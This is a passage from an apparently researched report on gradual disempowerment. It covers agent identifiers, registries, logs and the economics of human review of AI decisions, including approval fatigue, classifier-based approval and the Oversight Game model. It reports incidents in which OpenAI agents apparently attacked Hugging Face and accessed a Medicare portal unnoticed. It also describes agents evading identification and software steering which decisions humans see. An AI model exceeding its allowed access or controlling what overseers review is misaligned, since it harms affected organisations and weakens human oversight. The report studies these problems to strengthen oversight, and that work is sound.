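A share is still more informative than an absolute level. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, Duvenaud points to English aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land and had political connections but largely missed out on the new wealth. As far as he knows, they became only slightly poorer while the country became much richer, so their incomes alone would have given little sign of how far their position had declined.

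Unsupervised spending is a more relevant measure because it concerns who approves a decision, but "unsupervised" is hard to define. At the benefits office, every payment waits two days for a possible objection. If that counts as supervision, none of the office's benefit spending is unsupervised. If supervision means that a person has read the file, almost all of it is. A statistical agency would have to choose a definition before collecting any data, and would then need activity records showing who approved what.

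The website *Tracking AI Influence* is a public dashboard meant to gather measures of AI's influence on the economy, culture and social life, alongside recent news. It can only be as good as the figures others collect. There are also plans for a Gradual Disempowerment Index, but no values seem to have been published.

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Power Disparity Index*, propose combining several aspects of power, including its bases, means, scope and degree, into one indicator of who shapes the AI ecosystem. They recommend choosing its components through a process based on the Delphi method, in which experts usually answer questions over several rounds and revise their views. The index has not yet been calculated. It would track how power is distributed among the people and organisations involved with AI, not whether people keep power at all. If every company and ministry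 handed its decisions to software at the same rate, the disparity between them might not change.

The measures that have data each cover one company's customers, one company's staff, or a set of models under test. In *When AI Builds AI*, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says that evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. No data series tracks several institutions using the same definitions, although the long-term monitoring that RAND calls for depends on someone building one.

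Such a series could start with three measures from every agency: the share of decisions that took effect without anyone reading the file, the share that a person changed, and the result of RAND's proposed test of whether people could take over again. For the benefits office, the first two figures would be 98 per cent and 0.2 per cent.

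## Identifiers, registries and activity records for AI agents

To report those figures, an agency has to know which software made each decision and whether a person opened the file. Once claimants start using AI agents, it also has to know who it is dealing with. AI agents are AI systems that carry out tasks, such as completing and submitting forms, with little supervision.

Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI led three papers on infrastructure that could supply this information. The earliest, *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), proposes three tools. Agent identifiers show which agent took an action, real-time monitoring flags or blocks harmful actions, and activity logs record what an agent received and did. The tools are partly meant to reveal harms that are visible only in aggregate, such as a bias in hiring agents that can be seen only across many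 companies.

### What an identifier contains

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each instance of an AI system. An instance is roughly one chat session, with one user and one history. Instances of the same system can behave very differently because users give them different instructions or an attacker has hijacked one.

The simplest ID has two parts, written system:instance. All sessions with the same version of a product share the first part, and the second is unique to each session. The first part changes if the company replaces the underlying model or a customer trains it further on their own data. The ID also links to the developer's documentation of the system, a database of incidents involving the system, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that this one created.

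The links between instances matter because agents can pass work to other agents. In one scenario in the paper, a user tells an agent to run a telephone scam, and it creates sub-agents at several AI companies to make the calls. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's ID with the call record. When victims complain, investigators follow the links back to the original agent and its user. A user could break these links by copying the old conversation into a new session. To detect that, the AI company might have to compare its customers' conversations, which would be much more intrusive.

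An attacker might alter an ID on its way to the recipient, forge one in a well-known company's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Encrypted connections protect against alteration, and digital signatures protect against forgery. A cryptographic link between the ID and each output makes it hard for another agent to reuse the ID. These defences establish where an ID came from, but the information in it can still be wrong or out of date. As of April 2024, for example, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system's original documentation.

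### Who answers for the agent

AI agents are not legal entities, so a claimant or a court also needs to know which person or company is behind an agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes identity binding, in which someone verifies the identity of a person or company and links it to the agent. The identity doesn't have to be public. Anyone can read a car's number plate, but only some people can look up the owner. Similarly, a trusted intermediary could hold the name of an agent's user and release it only under agreed conditions, such as when someone brings a legal claim.

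*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) shows how to do this with protocols that websites already use. OAuth 2.0 lets a person give one service limited access to their account at another, so that a calendar can read flight bookings, for instance. OpenID Connect also lets a service confirm who the person is. South and colleagues build on both protocols with three tokens (small digital credentials).

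The user's ID token identifies the person, as in an ordinary login. The agent-ID token identifies the agent and can include its documentation and known limitations. The delegation token, which the user signs, refers to the other two and specifies what the agent may do and when that permission expires. It can also include an address where services can record the agent's actions.

Users would probably prefer to set these limits in plain language, but an instruction such as "don't touch anything sensitive" is too vague for a computer to enforce reliably. South and colleagues therefore suggest that a language model turn the instruction into a formal list of files and services the agent may use. Once the user has checked the list, ordinary software enforces it, so the limits hold even if someone tricks the agent.

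### One claim, from filing to audit

Suppose that a claimant asks her AI assistant to apply to the benefits office for a disability payment. She lets it submit one claim and read the reply, but not change her bank details. The permission expires after 30 days. (The claim and the figures that follow from it are illustrations.)

| Step | What happens | Who checks | What the record holds |
|---|---|---|---|
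| Delegation | The claimant registers her assistant and signs the delegation token | An identity provider confirms who she is | The agent's ID, its limits and the expiry date |
| Filing | The assistant submits the form with its tokens | The office's server checks the signatures, limits and expiry date | The time, the tokens and a copy of the form |
| Decision | The office's software refuses the claim | An official, if one opens the file | The software version, underlying model, benefit rules, outcome and any official who read the file |
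| Audit | An auditor asks why the office refused the claim | The auditor compares the entries | The question, the answer and who asked |

The office also needs a registry of the AI systems it runs. *Who Governs the Machine?*, a 2026 proposal for governing AI identities, would give each agent a permanent identifier tied to its model version and settings, and name a human owner for it. Every log entry would include the identifier, the policy that applied and the type of data involved. The log would also have to be tamper-evident. One common way to do this is to include in each entry a short code computed from the previous entry, so that if someone changes an old entry, the code in the next one no longer matches.

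The auditor can learn from these records that version 4 of the software refused the claim under a particular rule, that nobody opened the file during the two-day objection period, and which manager is responsible for the system. If the assistant misstated the claimant's income, the auditor can see the error in the stored form. The office's own log is enough for all of this if it includes the fields in the table.

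### A question no single log can answer

Now suppose the auditor asks what share of the region's decisions had no human input, and what share rests on a single model.

| Agency | Decisions a week | Nobody opened the file | Made with model A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits office | 10,000 | 9,800 | 10,000 |
| Housing agency | 4,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Tax authority | 6,000 | 4,200 | 1,000 |
| Whole region | 20,000 | 16,000 (80%) | 15,000 (75%) |

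Each agency can fill in only its own row. The three agencies may have bought their software from different vendors without knowing that it all runs on model A. They could all make the same mistake, like the three appeals boards that used copies of one model.

The auditor can fill in this table without seeing the logs, because each agency can count its own entries and send three numbers. But the agencies all have to use the same definition of human input. They also have to record the model behind each decision, because a product's name may not show which model it uses.

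A third question, how many people were refused by both the benefits office and the housing agency, is harder because the agencies can't answer it by adding up their totals. They would have to match individual claimants using a common code for each person, and anyone with access to the codes could follow people from one agency to another.

Chan's three papers supply most of the parts for such queries, but none designs a complete one. *Visibility into AI Agents* suggests that summary statistics from identifiers could show governments how widely agents operate in high-risk settings. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* describes "oversight layers" that can record a person's approval of an action. It also describes separate channels for agents' traffic, which would make agents' economic effects easier to measure. To limit its scope, it leaves out how infrastructure could help with more diffuse effects,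 such as widespread unemployment. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) urges governments to support identifiers that independent researchers could analyse, which would help only if the identifiers included the right fields.

Financial regulation offers a precedent. As Chan and colleagues note in *Visibility into AI Agents*, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission collects identifying information on traders whose positions exceed a certain size so that it can combine their data across accounts and brokers. Each broker may see only a harmless-looking part of a position that is large enough in total to move a market.

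### What exists in 2026

Staufer, Feng and colleagues' *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) is the most detailed survey of agents on the market. It records 45 pieces of information on each of 30 widely used products, as of 31 December 2025. The researchers relied on public documents and correspondence with the companies, and did not test how the agents behaved.

For 21 of 30 AI agents, a survey found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent was an AI system. Only seven had stable, published technical details that websites could use to recognise them. One, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically so that websites could verify where they came from. Six were set up to look like ordinary web browsers.

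Of the 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact, 135 had no public information. Twelve agents either gave users no way to monitor their usage or only notified them when they reached a limit. Four companies provided substantive comments when the researchers asked for corrections.

Apart from those made by Chinese developers, nearly all the agents relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families, which suggests that many apparently separate services could share a fault. But the index counts products rather than decisions, so it can't be used to measure how much of a region's work depends on each model. Nine of the agents let customers choose among models from different companies, and some business products choose the model automatically, so the auditor couldn't work this out even from a complete list of products.

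The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The initiative supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols and research on agent security and identity, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*. The same month, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) published a draft project plan, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports that the project would examine logs that trace an action to the agent and then to the human who delegated the authority.

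Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), which NIST published in October, sets out ten principles shaped in part by more than 600 responses to a draft. Under these principles, each agent has its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and only minimal, temporary and revocable access. People are more involved when the stakes are higher, and the agent can't alter the record of its actions. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*.

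Payment companies and AI developers have moved faster. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes its own protocol and describes three existing ones. Google's Agent Payments Protocol ties a user's signed authorisation to the contents of a specific transaction and returns a receipt. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, standardises how agents check out at online shops. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets merchants verify an agent.

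All three help establish that a transaction is genuine. The protocol in *Provable Authority* goes a little further towards aggregate oversight, because it checks each action against both a limit for single transactions and a running total. That would stop an agent from spending a large budget in many small payments, but the total covers only the authority that one organisation has delegated.

Merchants have good reason to demand these identifiers because they lose money to fraud, but they do not need to know what share of a region's decisions depends on one model. Identifiers for security and payments may therefore spread without help from regulators, while the fields needed for aggregate oversight will probably stay empty unless a law or a public buyer requires them. Filling in these fields would take little extra work once an agency has a working log, so competitors would gain little by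 skipping them.

In August 2026, the US intelligence official Doug Cossa said that federal agencies had no unified system for establishing the identity of AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

Legal duties are patchy too. *AI Identity* (2026) finds no US federal law on AI identity and no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous agents. The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. For high-risk systems, which include software that public authorities use to assess benefit claims, the Act also requires automatic logs and registration in an EU database. The EU has postponed these high-risk duties to December 2027 at the earliest, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). Even then, the database will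 list systems but not the individual agents or decisions that an auditor would need to count.

### Agents that carry no identifier

Identifiers help only with agents that carry them, and people who want to cause harm have good reason to leave them off. Some ordinary companies also don't want their agents to be identifiable. Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an agent, argues that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant" when they fetch content for a user. Staufer and colleagues report that Perplexity uses this argument to justify letting its assistants ignore websites' instructions to automated visitors. Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent.

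One reply is that an agent usually needs someone else's service to do anything important. Banks, telephone companies and benefits offices can refuse high-stakes requests from agents without an ID, or limit how many they accept. Web browsers put similar pressure on websites to adopt secure connections by warning users about sites without them. But an agent can imitate a person using an ordinary web page, and tests that distinguish humans from software are getting less reliable. A person with a valid ID could also lend it to someone else.

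Tracing an agent's actions can take weeks, even for the company running it. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that it had been attacked from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI found on 20 July, about a week after the attack, that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the technical report it published in August. In a separate incident, OpenAI agents accessed a Medicare portal in June 2026, and OpenAI did not learn of it until around two months later, in August.

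A signed identifier on each request might have let the affected organisations contact OpenAI straight away. But this would have worked only if OpenAI's systems had attached the identifier in a way the agents could not avoid. Two incidents are too few to estimate how much time identifiers would usually save.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace an unknown agent without requiring every agent to register. An investigator places a "canary", a distinctive piece of text, in material the agent will read. The AI company then searches its own records for the canary to find the account behind the agent. A simple phrase works almost perfectly if nobody is trying to hide. For adversaries who filter or rewrite what the agent reads, the paper proposes embedding the canary in the meaning of the text, so that removing it also makes the agent worse at its task. This method could help an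 investigator trace one agent, but it requires the company's cooperation and can't show how many other agents are at work.

### Privacy and control of the registry

If agents handle people's shopping, medical appointments and benefit claims, a log of what the agents do also records details of their users' lives. Governments could demand the log, advertisers could exploit it, and criminals could steal it. People may also be less willing to report wrongdoing through an agent tied to their name. Many business customers already pay for AI services that promise not to keep logs.

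Chan and colleagues reply in *Visibility into AI Agents* that different users of the records need different levels of detail. A statistician may need only totals, while an investigator may need one named person's records and should have to show why they are needed. Real-time monitoring can also block some harmful actions without storing anything. But an agency that stores nothing can't later work out which of its decisions had human input.

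For totals, the paper suggests differential privacy, although it does not design a scheme. The idea is to add random noise to a count, so that the published result reveals almost nothing about any single record. If D and D′ are two sets of records that differ by one entry, then for every possible result r,

$$P(M(D)=r) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(M(D')=r)$$

Here M is the noisy count, and a smaller ε gives stronger protection. With ε at 0.1, one person's record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.1. A standard method achieves this by adding noise that averages 1/ε, or 10 decisions, in size. That hardly affects the region's count of 16,000 unread decisions, but it would ruin a count of the 12 people in one village whom two agencies both refused.

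Repeated counts weaken the protection. If someone appears in every weekly count for a year, the factor can rise from 1.1 to about 180. The auditor would have to limit the number of questions, add more noise or publish less often. Differential privacy protects only the published totals, so each agency still has to secure the underlying records.

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a national agent-identity layer in China that aims to make agents accountable without disclosing who is behind them. The layer uses split knowledge, which divides information so that no single holder has all of it. This could protect users from the businesses their agents deal with, but it offers much less protection against a government that can order all the holders to cooperate.

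Whoever runs the registry also gains power. If every agency accepts only registered agents, the registrar can revoke the ID of a claimant's assistant and stop it from filing with any of them. In terms of RAND's coalition model, the registrar could block decisions in which it has no formal role. The danger is greater if only a few large AI companies can issue IDs, because people would then have to use those companies' agents to access public services.

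To limit this power, Chan and colleagues recommend in *IDs for AI Systems* that services experiment with IDs in high-stakes settings but still admit agents without them. They also point to Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that automatically gives websites free security certificates, as a model for serving people who run their own agents. South and colleagues discuss credentials that many organisations can issue and that let users disclose only the facts a service needs. Such credentials reduce dependence on a single provider, but withdrawing a compromised one takes more work.

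If there are many issuers, however, they may compete by being lenient. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies but often failed to check them. One study found that websites with its seal were less trustworthy than those without it. A public registrar with independent courts to hear appeals might avoid both problems, but the government would still control who could use an agent.

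### Records nobody reads

Detailed records alone don't give anyone influence. *Visibility into AI Agents* concedes that people harmed by agents may lack the power to intervene even if they understand what happened. Naming an owner doesn't necessarily help either. *Who Governs the Machine?* calls for owners who are accountable in substance as well as form, but the benefits office could name one of its two remaining officials as owner, making her answerable for 9,800 decisions a week that nobody had read. In Douer and Meyer's terms, she would have role responsibility for all of those decisions but causal responsibility for almost none.

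Aggregate queries are a partial answer, because nobody has to read the underlying files to run them. A computer can count the region's 16,000 unread decisions in seconds, while reading them at 24 minutes each would take 160 officials a full week. A legislature could learn from the count that people had stopped reviewing most decisions, and agencies that saw model A's share rising could decide to buy a different system. But people would still have to read at least some of the files to find out whether the decisions were right.

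## Making human review cheap enough to keep

Reading files costs money, and an organisation will usually pay for it only while it gets enough in return. Suppose a reviewer costs c per decision and causes a delay that costs d. The software is wrong with probability p, the reviewer catches a mistake with probability q, and an uncaught mistake does harm L, of which the organisation itself bears a share θ. Review then pays for itself if

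$$p\,q\,\theta L > c + d$$

Say that the benefits office's software summarises each file well enough for an official to check a decision in six minutes instead of 24. Checking all 10,000 weekly claims takes 1,000 hours, or 25 officials. An official who costs 50,000 a year costs about 25 an hour, so each check costs 2.50. The software gets 4 per cent of claims wrong, and officials catch half of the mistakes in the files they read. A wrong decision does 1,000 worth of harm, mostly to the claimant, and the office bears a tenth of that in appeals and corrections. Payments wait two days anyway, so d is zero. (These figures, like the others for the office, are illustrative.)

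A check is then worth 0.04 × 0.5 × 100, or 2.00, to the office, which loses 0.50 every time an official opens a file. The same check is worth 20.00 to the office and its claimants together. A contractor that skipped review would save 1.25 million a year in salaries, and its faster service would also give it an advantage in a business where customers dislike waiting.

Better software weakens the case for review. If the error rate fell to 0.4 per cent, a check would be worth only 2.00, even to an office that bore all the harm.

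Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory of the whole economy on a similar comparison. A firm automates a task when the cost of having AI do it, c_A, is below the human wage w. It can afford to check the result only if the cost of verification, c_H, is below a budget B, which depends on what the task is worth and who pays for failures. They write

$$c_H = \frac{w\,t_{fb}}{S}$$

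where t_fb is the time until a mistake comes to light and S is the reviewer's experience. More computing power keeps lowering c_A, but c_H depends on human time and experience, so more and more tasks become cheap to automate and too expensive to check. Catalini and colleagues call this region the "Runaway Risk Zone". Hiring better experts may not help, because their pay can rise faster than their speed.

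The theory explains why people readily use AI for protein structures and mathematical proofs, where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. But Catalini and colleagues don't estimate any of these costs from data, and their formula for c_H measures how long a mistake stays hidden more than the work of looking for it. Under the formula, c_H would be about 180 times as high for a wrongful refusal that surfaces after six months as for a duplicate payment that surfaces the next day, although an official might need six minutes to check either.

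### Choosing which files to read

The office's two remaining officials have 80 hours a week between them, enough for 800 six-minute checks. They could pick claims at random, use a fixed rule to select risky ones (such as those involving large sums or disputed medical evidence), or let the software escalate the claims on which its confidence is lowest. Suppose the rule selects claims with an error rate of 15 per cent and the software, which has more information about its own uncertainty, escalates claims with an error rate of 30 per cent.

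| Method | Files read | Wrong decisions among them | Corrected | Value of one check to the office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 10,000 | 400 | 200 | 2.00 |
| Random sample | 800 | 32 | 16 | 2.00 |
| Risky cases only | 800 | 120 | 60 | 7.50 |
| Escalation by the software | 800 | 240 | 120 | 15.00 |

Escalation corrects more than half as many mistakes as full review, with less than a tenth of the work. Its value to the office is also six times its cost, so the office would choose it even if no law required it.

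When software escalates only the decisions it is unsure of, it controls which ones people see, which is a form of agenda control. If it misreads disability law in 100 claims a week and is confident in its reading, it will escalate none of them. A fixed rule for escalation leaves that choice with people but misses any kind of mistake the people who wrote it didn't foresee.

Random sampling corrects few mistakes, but it can reveal ones that nobody expected. If the officials checked 100 random files a week and recognised half of the misreadings in them, they would have a 39 per cent chance of finding at least one in the first week and a 98 per cent chance within eight weeks. Taking those 100 checks away from escalated files would mean about 13 fewer corrections a week. That is a modest loss in return for discovering mistakes that the software does not escalate, but an office that judged its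 reviewers by the number of corrections they made would not accept it.

### A software company that doubled its output

The best evidence that review becomes the bottleneck comes from programming. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling, within a year, the number of pull requests each engineer completed (proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect).

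The company reached the target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and the changes grew larger, so developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces. Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
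|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one human | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | about 19% | about 84% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many as before without commenting. After adjusting for size, changes labelled as AI-written took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to completion than other changes by the same author in the same month. As He and colleagues put it, the company kept pace "by routing work around human review rather than by reviewing faster".

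The company's data gave little reason to worry about this. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Both measures miss slow damage, such as code that nobody understands well enough to repair. He and colleagues also warn that other firms may see smaller gains in output, because this company was unusually favourable to AI and set no limits on what developers could spend on it.

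Evidence from open-source projects is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related projects at 224 organisations. About 80 per cent of pull requests without signs of AI got a human review throughout the period, and the rate for those with signs of AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very active people accounted for it. Among contributors classed as "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, to below 30 per cent. The low starting rate shows that some of these people were already working with little review.

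*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a human with AI were closed without explicit review. Those from developers with little ownership of the code passed faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. The reverse was true for pull requests written without AI.

### Approving without looking

People may be recorded as having reviewed an action they paid little attention to. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask users for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Some users turned the permission requests off. The Decoder, reporting on an Anthropic study, says that new users let the agent do everything without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that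 this share rises with experience.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 per cent of the requests they do get. Most commands are probably safe and deserve approval, so this figure, like a low ResQu score, could reflect either agreement or inattention.

A test with commands known to be dangerous can make that distinction. The developer site Hyrax reports that human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6 per cent, and an automated classifier stopped 937, or 89 per cent. The human rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent once testers had answered 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

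These results affect whether the inequality holds. If fatigue cuts the officials' catch rate from 50 per cent to 5 per cent, a check at the benefits office costs 2.50 but is worth only 2.00, even when the office bears all of the harm. An organisation can therefore overload its reviewers, see that they catch almost nothing, and reasonably conclude that it should stop paying them.

Anthropic drew a similar conclusion and made the classifier the default for individual and team plans, though not for its Enterprise plan, according to Hyrax. Anthropic sells the product and published the comparison itself, so an independent test would be useful, but the gap between the human testers and the classifier is large. If people and the classifier made unrelated mistakes, adding the human testers would have stopped only about 16 of the 116 commands the classifier missed.

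The best argument for keeping a human reviewer is that the person's errors may well be unrelated to the software's. Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI system checking another AI system may share its blind spots, so that the measured amount of verification rises while real reliability falls. Their model includes a penalty for correlated errors, but they don't estimate its size. The benefits office could do so by having officials carefully decide a sample of claims that both the software and its AI checker had passed.

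Hyrax also reports that users reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans, compared with 3 per cent of its individual requests. The difference suggests people pay more attention to one large question than to dozens of small ones, though plans may simply contain more to disagree with. An official could have more influence by spending an hour examining how the software will apply a new rule to 400 claims than by confirming ten of the resulting decisions.

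### Teaching a system when to ask

Human reviewers would tire less if a system consulted them only on decisions that mattered. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, try to train this behaviour without changing the AI agent. The agent proposes an action, and a separate control layer either lets it act ("play") or refers it to a human ("ask"). At the same time, the human chooses whether to "trust" or "oversee". The human can replace the action or shut the agent down only if the layer's choice is "ask" and the human's is "oversee". In the other three combinations, the proposed action goes ahead.

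So a human who wants to intervene can't unless the system asks. Overman and Bayati chose this arrangement to find out what would make a system ask when people can't force an intervention.

Their main theorem states that if the AI gains by acting alone in some situation instead of asking, the human does not lose. It needs two conditions. First, the interaction must be a Markov potential game, which means that there is a shared quantity Φ such that when either player changes its own behaviour, its expected payoff changes by exactly as much as Φ does. The human's payoff can then be written as

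$$V^{H} = \Phi + U^{H}(\pi_{AI})$$

where U^H is a remainder that depends only on the AI's behaviour, π_AI. The second condition, the ask-burden assumption, is that this remainder doesn't fall when the AI stops asking. The proof is short. If the AI gains by not asking, Φ has risen, and since U^H has not fallen, their sum can't have fallen either.

The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the two players the same reward:

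$$R = -\lambda\,[\text{unsafe action}] - c_{ask}\,[\text{AI asks}] - c_{over}\,[\text{human oversees}]$$

Each bracket is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. With identical rewards, the first theorem is almost trivial, because whatever benefits one player benefits the other. A second theorem is more useful. If the players can avoid every unsafe action, the safe pair of strategies with the least oversight is stable, meaning that neither player can cut oversight further on its own without risking an unsafe action.

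Overman and Bayati also prove weaker versions for players whose rewards differ slightly. If each player's reward can differ from the shared one by up to κ per step, the human may lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor on future rewards. When γ is 0.99, this bound is 400κ, so small differences could add up to a large loss in the worst case.

The first test of the idea used a simulated agent whose usual route crossed newly added lava. The human player could recognise lava but didn't know the way to the goal, so it corrected the agent by choosing a random safe move. During training, violations fell from about 15 per cent to zero, and the share of steps on which the two players intervened fell from about half to 28 per cent.

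The second test used 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant handles tasks such as email, payments or smart locks, but the user's instructions omit something important. In one, the user asks it to place a first trade without giving an amount. Two copies of a language model learned to act as the control layer and the human. In 30 held-out scenarios, the layer asked at 99.4 per cent of risky points, and the simulated human oversaw at 99.8 per cent of them. At safe points, the layer asked 3.9 per cent of the time and the simulated human oversaw 2.7 per cent of the time.

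That is close to ideal, but the simulated human never gets tired. The researchers also marked the risky points in advance and attached penalties to them, which gave both models immediate feedback that a benefits office would lack.

The reward would make the office's software weigh costs as a cost-conscious manager does. If officials corrected every mistake they looked at, the software would ask whenever the chance of error times the penalty λ exceeded the combined cost of asking and overseeing. With a combined cost of 2.50 and a penalty of 100, it would ask about claims with more than a 2.5 per cent chance of error. Raising the penalty to 1,000 would lower that threshold to 0.25 per cent, so whoever sets λ decides how much say people have.

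The ask-burden assumption is the most problematic one for cumulative delegation. It rules out any case in which people benefit from being asked apart from the shared payoff. But being asked can keep officials in practice and in a position to refuse an unfair order. The shared reward counts human involvement only as a burden, so the method looks for the smallest amount that prevents the unsafe actions on a list. As the software improves, that amount could shrink to nothing while the theorem remained true.

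### Guarantees, critiques and reasons

Calibrated deferral uses statistics to decide when the software should ask a person. The office picks a confidence level above which the software may decide alone. It then draws a random sample of past claims above that level and has officials decide them carefully from scratch. If the software got 17 out of 1,000 wrong, the office can be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate in this group is below about 2.6 per cent. If that is acceptable, the software decides claims above that level and passes the rest to people. If not, the office raises the level and tests again on a fresh sample.

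Reviewing the sample takes 400 hours, or ten officials for a week, but the office doesn't have to repeat it every week. The guarantee applies only to claims like those in the sample, so if a new benefit rule came in, the office couldn't rely on it until it tested again. The guarantee also covers only the average error rate, so the software could be wrong about one in five of the 300 claimants with a rare condition and still pass.

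AI can also make each check faster. A summary that links every statement to a page of the file lets an official verify the important points without reading everything. AI can also write a critique that makes the best case against the proposed decision, for example that the software overlooked a doctor's letter on page 14. This gives the official a specific question to settle. But she may then see only what is in the summary or critique. If the same model wrote the decision and the critique, it may have missed the letter both times.

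An interface can instead hide the proposal until the official has recorded her own decision and the reason for it. This guards against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, because she decides before she sees the output. It also gives the office a record of what she would have done alone, which a log of confirmed proposals can't show. But it uses up most of the time the software saved. At 24 minutes each, 50 such files a week would take 20 of the officials' 80 hours.

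Recording reasons first might not improve decisions either. In Douer and Meyer's experiments, people paired with a strong system already relied too much on their own judgement. Recording reasons first is probably most useful on a small random sample, to learn how often people and software disagree.

### More reviewed decisions, less influence

Faster review can lead an organisation to delegate more. A pensions agency might have 20 officials who decide 2,000 claims a week, at 24 minutes each. If checking an AI decision also takes 24 minutes, the agency gains nothing by handing claims to AI and reviewing them all. If a check takes six minutes, the agency can cut the work from 800 hours a week to 200 and let 15 officials go. People then spend a quarter as long on each claim, and they confirm an answer instead of working one out. Yet the number of AI decisions reviewed by a human rises from zero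 to 2,000 a week, which could be mistaken for an improvement in oversight.

The company that He and colleagues studied shows the same pattern on a larger scale. People there reviewed more pull requests, but a smaller share of the total. If the 3.1-fold rise in pull requests and the change in review rates are measured from about the same starting point, the number with a human review rose about 2.4-fold and the number with a written human comment rose about 1.7-fold, while the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold.

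This doesn't prove that easier review caused the extra delegation, because at that company AI had made code easier to write, but human review had not sped up. Anthropic's figures are closer to a test. The company reports that, among its business customers, developers who use its classifier complete about 25 per cent more pull requests, since the agent no longer has to stop for approval. But those developers chose to switch and may have been more productive anyway. The change also removed human approvals instead of making them easier. Nobody seems to have measured how delegation changes when human review gets faster.

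The effect should depend on whether the number of decisions can grow. A software company can always write more code, but the benefits office gets 10,000 claims a week however little it spends on deciding them. Faster checks could therefore raise the share of claims that its two officials read from 2 per cent to 8, but only if the office's managers kept both officials. The managers could instead have the same 200 files read in 20 hours and cut staff again.

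### What survives competition

Escalation and automated checks need no legal protection, because they save an organisation more than they cost. Full review, review of random samples, and having reviewers record their reasons first are harder to keep. At the benefits office, each costs more than it returns to the office, even though claimants would gain far more than the office would lose.

Catalini and colleagues propose closing this gap with liability. In their model, organisations check too little because they bear only part of the harm they cause and because others share the benefits of what they learn. Strict liability or compulsory insurance would make them willing to spend more on checking. At the benefits office, full review would break even if the office bore 12.5 per cent of the harm instead of 10.

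But liability only keeps review in place while the review prevents enough harm to justify its cost. If the software's error rate fell below 0.5 per cent, full review would cost more than it saved, even if the office paid the whole cost of every mistake. The office would then drop it, and nobody would be left to notice or resist an unfair rule that the software applied without error.

A law would have to require human involvement for its own sake to keep people involved at that point. Sahoo (2026) argues for such a law in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*. He expects institutions to treat human deliberation as an expensive delay and remove it. He wants constitutions to reserve some high-impact decisions for people, arguing that people lose the ability to deliberate when they don't use it. His simulations, in which weaker safeguards delay the point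 of no return from 15–20 years to 25–35, are speculative and provide little evidence for the timing. The argument for a legal minimum doesn't depend on the simulations, since it follows from the inequality.

If the law required a human to review a certain share of decisions, an office could comply with silent approvals. A better rule would test whether reviewers notice mistakes. An inspector could slip files with known mistakes into the queue, as in the test of dangerous commands, and require officials to catch, say, half of them. An office that gave each official 1,000 files a week would probably fail and have to hire more officials or send them fewer files.

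Cheaper review helps keep a legal minimum in place, even where it can't replace one. If each file took six minutes, a law requiring officials to read every refusal would require eight officials instead of 30. A contractor offering to do the job with two could then promise to save six salaries instead of 28.

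## Keeping human overseers competent

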